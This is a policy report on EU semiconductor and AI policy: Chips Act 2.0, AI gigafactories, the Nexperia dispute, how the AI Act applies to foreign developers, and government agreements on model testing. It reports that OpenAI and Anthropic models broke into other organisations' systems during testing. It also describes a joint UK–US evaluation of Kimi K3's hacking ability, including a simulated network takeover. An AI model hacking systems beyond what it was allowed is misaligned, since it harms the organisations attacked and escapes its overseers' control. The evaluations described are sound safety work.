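| Open Source Strategy | Non-binding | Published by the Commission |
| Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy | Non-binding | Published by the Commission |

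Parliament's industry committee is handling Chips Act 2.0, and ministers debated it on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). The European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, adopted its opinion on 2 December and asked for faster procedures, as its *Chips Act 2.0* reports. Both proposals can still change considerably.

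### Gigafactories with American chips

An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre for training and running AI models. The EU already supports 19 smaller sites called AI factories, the largest of which have the equivalent of about 25,000 H100 chips. The Commission first planned five gigafactories with at least 100,000 each. In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven.

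Up to four AI gigafactory projects can each receive €500 million from the EU, and up to three larger ones can each receive €1 billion, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* from CDE Almería, a Spanish university's EU documentation centre. The participating countries will match this €5 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors. Divided among seven sites, the total of €30 billion is a little over €4 billion each, a plausible price for about 100,000 accelerators.

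The EU and 18 member states will pay by buying computing time in advance. Private consortia will own and operate the sites, so they will bear much of the risk that other customers do not come. Bids for the larger projects were due on 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller projects to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not yet approved their share of the money. The winners should sign contracts in 2027 and start operating within 18 months.

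According to the American broadcaster WOKV, the seven sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's existing AI factories. Europe would still be far behind the United States. If each site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would provide 700,000 in total, less than 4% of the American capacity that RAND projects for 2030. According to Silicon Continent, a single site under construction in France would have 1.1 million. The gigafactories could have more capacity than this estimate, since newer chips count as several H100s each.

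Sieker doubts that the sites will find enough users for their stated purpose. Only a frontier developer needs 100,000 accelerators at once, and Europe has one serious candidate, Mistral. Sieker recommends offering computing power and technical support to many smaller customers instead, such as hospitals, manufacturers and universities. This seems to match European demand better, though it would make the sites less useful for training a European frontier model.

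Most of the chips will almost certainly be American. Bidders may buy from Europe or from "likeminded countries", and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. It hopes the sites will later create demand for processors designed, and eventually made, in Europe.

A gigafactory would still make Europe somewhat less dependent. A foreign cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, whereas an accelerator in a European building keeps working even if its maker stops selling to Europe. The United States would still influence replacements, expansion and technical support. Chips fall behind the frontier within a few years, so Europe would gradually lose this protection unless it could buy or make the next generation.

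### The $40 billion purchase

The letters of intent follow from the trade framework that the EU and the United States announced in a joint statement on 21 August 2025. The United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods, including chips, at 15%. The EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial products. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

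The EU cannot place such an order itself, because companies buy most chips. The gigafactories could not buy them all either. Their entire budget is €30 billion, or about $35 billion at 2025 exchange rates, and it also has to cover buildings, cooling and power. Private data centres would have to buy a large part of the rest, and many would have bought American chips anyway. The statement gave no deadline for the purchases, so the figure is closer to a forecast than to a commitment.

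In the same passage, the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to facilitate chip exports once those requirements were in place, which tied European access to chips to alignment on controls. The statement did not define the requirements, but they could include checks on who rents computing power in a European data centre. The American rule of November 2026 imposed such checks before the EU had written its own.

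The joint statement is a political text rather than a treaty, but the EU needed legislation to cut its tariffs. The European Parliament suspended work on that legislation in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. In June, SEMI Europe said approval was imminent. The chip purchases did not depend on the legislation, and by the end of July the Commission was presenting its letters of intent as a follow-up to the deal.

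### How the Nexperia case escalated

In autumn 2025 the Netherlands tried to keep control of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and the dispute affected car factories on three continents. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech took control of Nexperia in 2019, and the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024.

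On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, a change that would have covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used in this way before. The law allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government said it feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive within days.

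The dates suggest American pressure, and court documents partly support that. They show that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting on American instructions and cited its own concerns about management. American pressure and these concerns may both have played a part.

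China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe, largely in Hamburg, but it sent about 70% of the resulting chips to China for packaging. The Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's headquarters but not over the Chinese plant that packaged these chips. Later that month Nexperia's European management stopped sending wafers to the plant, which made the shortage worse.

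Many companies make parts similar to Nexperia's, but carmakers have to test and approve a replacement before they install it, which can take months, and some had only a few weeks' stock. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, the German supplier Bosch cut working hours, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. A government can therefore gain short-term leverage even through a product with many suppliers if customers cannot switch quickly.

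The United States and China settled the immediate crisis. After President Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China began exempting civilian shipments, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November. But the European and Chinese parts of Nexperia remained in conflict, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management.

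The Dutch government acted under national law, so other EU governments had no vote on the order, although German factories bore much of the disruption. The EU also had no part in the deal that restored supplies. A joint European decision might have provoked the same ban, but governments that consulted each other first might have asked where the chips went after leaving Hamburg and told carmakers to build up stocks.

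Chips Act 2.0 would try to reveal such dependencies earlier. Companies could share supply-chain information on a common platform. After a warning, the Commission could question individual companies, but those that had joined the platform would not have to answer. They would share only aggregated data that was not commercially sensitive, which might well not show that one plant in China finishes most of a company's chips.

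### What the EU can do under pressure

The EU's strongest defensive law is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council then has about eight weeks to decide whether it amounts to coercion. That decision requires a qualified majority of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If negotiations then fail, the Commission can impose countermeasures, from tariffs to limits on foreign companies' investments, services and access to public contracts.

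China's export ban on Nexperia might have qualified, since China wanted the Dutch order withdrawn. But an examination and a Council decision could have taken six months. Carmakers were running short of chips within three weeks, and the worst was over within six weeks. The instrument is better suited to long disputes, or to deterring a government that expects a long dispute.

The instrument might also apply to the United States. The MATCH Act would restrict trade in Dutch machines unless the Netherlands adopted particular licensing policies, which comes close to the instrument's definition of coercion. The possible countermeasures include restrictions on exports, even of goods already under export control. Because one country cannot block a qualified majority, the EU could in principle use ASML's machines as leverage without the Dutch government's consent, though the other members would be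 very reluctant to force this on the Netherlands.

Other countermeasures would also harm the EU. It could exclude American cloud companies from public contracts, for example, but many public bodies could not quickly find another supplier. In January 2026 President Macron called for using the EU's anti-coercion instrument in response to the tariffs Trump had threatened over Greenland. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had to decide. The prospect of a European response may have helped, but there were other reasons, including falling share prices.

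Investment screening is meant to prevent problems like Nexperia. A government reviews a foreign takeover on security grounds and can block it or attach conditions. Since 2020, an EU regulation has let governments and the Commission exchange information and opinions on such deals, but the country concerned makes the decision. In December 2025, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in sensitive sectors, including semiconductors and AI, while leaving the final decision to member states.

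Screening does little about foreign ownership that already exists. The Dutch screening law covers only deals made since September 2020, a year after Wingtech took control of Nexperia, so Karremans had to rely on a law from 1952. Britain had broader powers, and in 2022 it ordered Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a Welsh chip factory. Even perfect screening would not have revealed the packaging problem, which arose from where Nexperia had put its own plants.

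The Commission is now working on a law to make companies spread their purchases across more suppliers. EU leaders asked for stronger trade defences in June 2026. SEMI Europe expects a proposal on supply-chain dependencies, which Lithuania would probably steer through the Council in the first half of 2027. Chinese officials had already threatened retaliation over an earlier idea to limit subsidised imports. A duty to diversify would raise European manufacturers' costs in normal years, before anyone knew which supplier would fail.

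## How the EU's AI rules reach foreign developers

The EU sets the terms on which foreign companies sell in Europe, though it has little say over whether they supply it at all. For AI, those terms are in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act is as unilateral as an American export control, because the EU adopted it without the agreement of the American or Chinese government. Unlike export controls, which restrict what may leave the United States, it governs what may enter a market of about 450 million people.

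### Who has to comply

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model or an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A system is an application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act also applies to foreign providers and users of a system if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A recruitment agency in Boston that uses AI to rank candidates for a bank in Paris may therefore have to comply, even if it sells no software in Europe.

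The rule on outputs applies only to AI systems, not to models. A model developer falls under the Act when it makes its model available in the EU, for instance as a download or through a paid connection to its servers. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act imposes duties on importers and distributors of systems but not of models, so the developer cannot leave its obligations to a European reseller.

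The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and models built only for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product goes on the market, an exemption that became important in 2026.

The Act does not cover chips because the EU wrote it as a product-safety law for the single market. The same chip can sort holiday photographs or screen asylum seekers, and legislators wanted to regulate the second use rather than the hardware. Computing power appears in the Act only as a measure of a model's size. European officials therefore cannot use the Act to control who rents AI chips in Frankfurt, but the American rule of November 2026 does restrict this.

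### An American laboratory launches a model in Europe

Suppose a Californian laboratory plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of 3.6 × 10²⁵.

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". It is then classed as a model with systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach the threshold in a month.

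The laboratory must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Because it can do the calculation before training starts, the deadline may pass long before there is a finished model to test. The laboratory can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

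Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A foreign provider also needs a representative in the EU. Because the Californian model is in the systemic-risk category, the laboratory must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must protect the model against theft, and assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as examples.

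The Act describes these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice turns them into procedures. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A laboratory that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating the levels of risk it will accept, and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model around the time of its launch. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and other serious harm within 15.

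Most leading Western laboratories have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption that it complies. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The laboratory can then launch its model without anyone's approval. But since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to the model to test it, order changes and require the company to withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

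The power to withdraw a model from the market is stronger but harder to use. If the Commission withdrew a leading American model, European customers would lose access to it, as they did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

### What the duties mean for a European customer

Suppose a software company in Milan uses the Californian model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of an AI system, with duties of its own. The American laboratory must give it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the laboratory does not, the company can complain through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

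Hiring tools count as high-risk under the Act, as do systems that help decide who gets a loan or a medical treatment. The Milan company will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check its data for bias, keep records and design the tool so that a person can overrule it. Before selling the tool, it must complete a conformity assessment, which it can do itself for hiring software. Employers that buy the tool will have to assign trained staff to supervise it and tell applicants about its use.

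If the company retrains the model heavily, it can also become a model provider. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used for the original training, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in this example. Few European software companies will come close to that.

The Italian authorities would supervise the Milan company. But if the American laboratory sold a competing tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that tool, so similar products can have different regulators. Many national regulators were slow to start. The deadline was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

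### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. This led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days before the deadline. It left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

| Date | What applies |
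|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that create sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from older generative systems |
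| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The Omnibus also moved most AI-enabled machinery from the Act's direct requirements to separate machinery rules. It gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, officials can inspect premises in the EU and seal records.

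A grace period extends the delay beyond the new dates for some products. If the Milan company launches its tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply until the company significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers later copies of an unchanged product. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, although software that depends on a rapidly changing model may be hard to leave unchanged.

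### Why the standards are late

The Omnibus cites late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. The Act requires, for example, "appropriate" accuracy and human oversight, but a company needs to know which tests to run and what records to keep. Harmonised European standards are meant to provide this detail. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

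CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write these standards at the Commission's request. National bodies nominate experts, many of them from companies, who draft the text by consensus in a joint committee. American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries. The draft goes out for public comment and a vote in which larger countries count for more. The Commission then checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.

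The Commission asked for ten sets of AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee had little existing work to draw on, because the leading international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with how an organisation runs its AI projects, whereas the Act concerns whether a particular product endangers people's health, safety or rights. Experts who agree on how to measure a machine's failure rate may still disagree about how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable. The first draft reached public comment only in October 2025, and the two associations shortened their procedures that month.

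Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, writes in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the postponement is meant to give companies the standards before the requirements apply. But the new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

### What the Commission has enforced so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the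 requests but did not name the recipients. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic then reported that its own models had hacked into three organisations, also during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. By October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

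It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an unplanned escape does not easily fit that definition. The Commission would have a stronger case that the Act applies if a model involved was already on sale in Europe. The Code of Practice is voluntary and cannot extend the law's reach, although its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life.

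The AI Office also has limited staff for these questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and the Commission plans to hire specialised companies for some of the testing.

### Bradford's conditions and a prediction from 2022

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that it depends on five conditions:

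- the market is too large for companies to give up
- the regulator has the expertise and power to enforce its rules
- the regulator chooses stricter rules than other governments do
- the rules protect people or things that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers
- companies find one worldwide standard easier or cheaper than a separate European version

EU rules may spread abroad *de facto*, when companies choose to apply them everywhere, or *de jure*, when foreign governments copy them into their own laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread in both ways.

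Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT's release. They tentatively predicted both kinds of effect for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto effect was most likely at large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can properly test that part of the prediction yet, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

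Frontier models only partly meet Bradford's conditions. The European market is large and its consumers don't relocate, but the AI Office is small for its task. The condition that companies apply a single standard everywhere is more likely to hold for training than for release. A laboratory is unlikely to pay for a second training run just for Europe, so a copyright policy or safety measure adopted during training will affect users everywhere. But the laboratory can easily delay the finished model's release in Europe or decide not to release it there.

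### How far the rules have spread through companies

Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). If users outside Europe get the watermark too, the Act seems to have a de facto effect beyond the EU. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data, and Google and Meta have promised to adopt or develop transparency and watermarking tools.

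Survey evidence of the EU AI Act's reach outside the EU is weaker than the headline figure suggests. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. In the underlying Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. The 47% therefore amounts to roughly 96 companies, or about 3% of the sample.

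Many of these companies may also sell in Europe and so have to follow the Act anyway. Their disclosures would then show the Act's legal reach rather than voluntary adoption elsewhere. Citing the Act is also weak evidence that a company has changed its products.

Several companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe, but mostly for reasons that predate the Act's model rules:

- Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months after its American launch, following questions from the Irish privacy regulator.
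- Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models in 2024 and for Llama 4 in 2025 excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Meta complained of unpredictable regulation after a dispute about training on European users' posts.
- Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms.
- OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU almost three months after the United States.

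All four cases began before August 2025, when the duties for model providers took effect. They support the view that EU digital regulation as a whole can delay products, but they are not evidence about the AI Act's model rules. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may now arrive in Europe a few weeks late while companies finish compliance work.

### Which governments have copied the Act

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few countries imitating the EU's AI Act in 2025. Peru had adopted similar laws, and Brazil's Senate had approved a bill with similar risk categories, though lobbying had weakened it. Canada's comparable bill lapsed when its parliament was suspended in January 2025. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred voluntary frameworks or existing laws. Norway is adopting the Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it generally has to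 adopt single-market rules.

South Korea borrowed the Act's language about risk and transparency but made the duties lighter. Developers of "high-impact" systems do not need an outside audit before launch, and fines are capped at 30 million won, which CEPA converts to about €21,000. CEPA attributes the limited copying of the Act to its complexity, its upfront costs and many governments' view that AI brings more benefit than danger.

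California's 2025 law on frontier models comes closer to the EU's approach to large models. It requires major developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also uses a computing power threshold, though at 10²⁶ operations it is ten times higher than the EU's. But American companies had begun publishing such frameworks before the Code of Practice existed, so the resemblance is weak evidence that California copied Europe.

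The evidence so far partly supports the 2022 prediction. Companies have adopted some transparency measures that are cheap to apply everywhere, but most large economies have declined to copy the law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) raises experimentalist governance, in which regulators set broad aims and revise the rules as they learn, as an alternative way to understand the Act. This approach describes the Omnibus fairly well. The prospect of further revisions also gives foreign governments a reason to wait before copying any of the rules.

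### The American objection and the EU's answer

American officials argue that EU digital rules burden American companies and act as trade barriers. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. That month President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations.

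On 25 August 2025, four days after the EU-US trade statement, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to restrict exports of American chips to them. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. The EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, called this blackmail. In December, after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million, the American trade office named European companies that might face restrictions, including Mistral.

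These disputes mainly concerned laws on online platforms and competition, but the same pressure could affect enforcement of AI rules. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned Bertuzzi that the Trump administration could treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as it did with the EU's competition rules for platforms.

The EU replies that it has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that the same rules apply to every company. The Act does treat American and European developers alike, but most of its systemic-risk duties fall on American companies because they build most of the largest models. This imbalance is not evidence of discrimination, since the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would apply equally to European developers if they built those models. Testing and documentation probably cost little compared with training a frontier model.

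The contents of the Omnibus suggest that it was not a concession to the United States. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which affect many European companies, but kept the enforcement date for general-purpose models, which mostly come from the United States. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay. American pressure may still influence how firmly the Commission uses its powers, though this will be harder to observe.

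### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag in AI

The best evidence that EU digital rules can reduce innovation comes from data protection. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the available apps left Google's store after the GDPR took effect and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. But the store also contained apps from developers outside Europe, so the result measures the burden of serving European users rather than a handicap specific to European companies.

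Direct estimates of the AI Act's cost are much less reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, predicted a cost of €31 billion over five years. It relied on a study for the Commission that put compliance costs at up to 17% of AI investment. The researchers who conducted that study replied that 17% was an upper limit for companies without suitable procedures and applied only to high-risk systems.

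The timing is also evidence against the AI Act as the main cause of Europe's lag in AI. European cloud providers were losing market share before the Act existed, and American laboratories had a clear lead when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment before launching many public chatbots, yet Chinese companies build some of the world's largest models. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it also lacks an independent frontier developer.

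Differences in capital are far larger than any plausible compliance cost. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Yurieva. Energy also puts European companies at a disadvantage. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, found that they paid two to three times as much for electricity as American companies.

The EU's market is also less unified than its population suggests. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between member states were equivalent to a 44% tariff on goods and a 110% tariff on services. Those estimates probably overstate the legal barriers, since they also reflect customers' preference for local suppliers. But a start-up expanding from Milan to Munich still faces different tax, employment and company law, and another language.

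Regulation probably matters more to that start-up than to a frontier laboratory. A large American developer can spread the cost of a compliance team over billions in revenue, while a small maker of hiring software has few sales to cover it. Until the standards are ready, the start-up cannot reliably estimate that cost, which may discourage investors before the high-risk duties apply.

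## Agreements between governments on testing and safety

A developer that sells a model in Europe, Britain and the United States may face questions about the model's safety from officials in all three. Since 2023 these governments and others have tried to agree on how to test advanced models, what to publish and whom to warn when something goes wrong. Most of the resulting agreements are voluntary.

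### What governments gain from common tests, and what they risk

Suppose three governments each test whether the same model can break into a company's network. One lets the model process 10 million tokens, another allows 100 million, and the third adds hacking tools. They might report success rates of, say, 5%, 30% and 60%. A minister who received these results could not tell how dangerous the model was, or compare it with a rival model that someone else had tested. If all three governments use the same method, differences in the results mostly reflect differences between models.

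Shared tests also make better use of scarce expertise. Few people can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, and many governments employ none of them. A small country could rely on another government's results, and a developer could go through one thorough evaluation instead of several shallow ones.

Governments can also warn one another. A jailbreak that works in Tokyo probably works in Madrid too, because users in both cities use the same model. Warnings are more useful if governments classify incidents the same way. If one country reports every attempted intrusion and another reports only successful ones, their combined records will be misleading.

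The main political risk is that governments will agree on weak common terms, because a text that all of them must sign can be no stricter than the most reluctant one will accept. Companies may then cite that text against a government that wants stricter rules.

Sharing results can also help attackers, since a report detailed enough for another laboratory to reproduce a successful attack is useful to them as well. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has seen the answers. The United States keeps the hacking benchmark in its June 2026 executive order classified, which avoids both problems but prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

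### The instruments, from most to least binding

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the only treaty among these agreements. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Governments that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people harmed by AI a way to complain.

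The treaty gives governments wide discretion. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country can choose whether to apply the same duties to other companies or address their risks another way. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It prescribes no technical tests for frontier models, and no court enforces it. Ratification changes little for the EU, which can implement most of the treaty through the AI Act.

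The G7's Hiroshima process is voluntary but more specific. Japan started it in 2023, and that October the seven governments and the EU published a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

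This makes companies easier to compare, but they decide how much detail to give, and the OECD does not check their answers against internal records. The EU's Code of Practice calls for similar information, but its regulator can demand documents.

Government AI institutes cooperate through a network that ten members agreed to create in 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it made up information that was not in a text it had been given. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The members wanted to learn how to test together as much as they wanted to learn about the models.

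In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States, both members, had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The Commerce Department also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The network's new name lets the United States cooperate on methods without endorsing a safety agenda that other governments might turn into rules.

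In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and an annual dialogue between governments. Neither can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. They include many countries that belong to none of the smaller groups. The panel publishes a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities and risks, but may not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

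### How Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two institutes did not need China's cooperation because Moonshot had already made the model available, but the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

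The browser-engine tests come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in these tests, but models also earn credit for earlier stages, such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable downloadable model.

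The other test, called The Last Ones, simulated a company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with a foothold in the network and could use up to 100 million tokens. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

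One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Still, the success shows that a downloadable model can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network without human help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

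The comparison also favors the American models because the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas an ordinary customer would meet more refusals. The institutes then placed the models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task and a 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds. Kimi K3's position on that scale is less certain than the others' because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

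The assessment delivered two of the expected benefits: it gave both governments the same figures, and it gave defenders a warning before the weights were due to be released. It did less to replace separate evaluations. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, alone, covering software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. UK AISI planned its own further tests of Kimi K3 once the weights were out. Neither institute could have stopped the release, since Moonshot answers to the Chinese government.

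### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting on AI risks at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 people joined by video. According to Government.nl, the leaders of nine countries signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed it: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

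The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six countries, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. It also names four civil society groups and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The three missing governments probably signed within a day, though this does not explain why Sakana AI is not on the later Dutch list.

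The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test protocols, benchmarks and results. The exception for sensitive findings is sensible, but the text does not specify who decides what counts as sensitive, so a developer could apply the label to a result that is merely embarrassing. Publishing benchmarks in the repository could also make them less reliable if developers train models on them.

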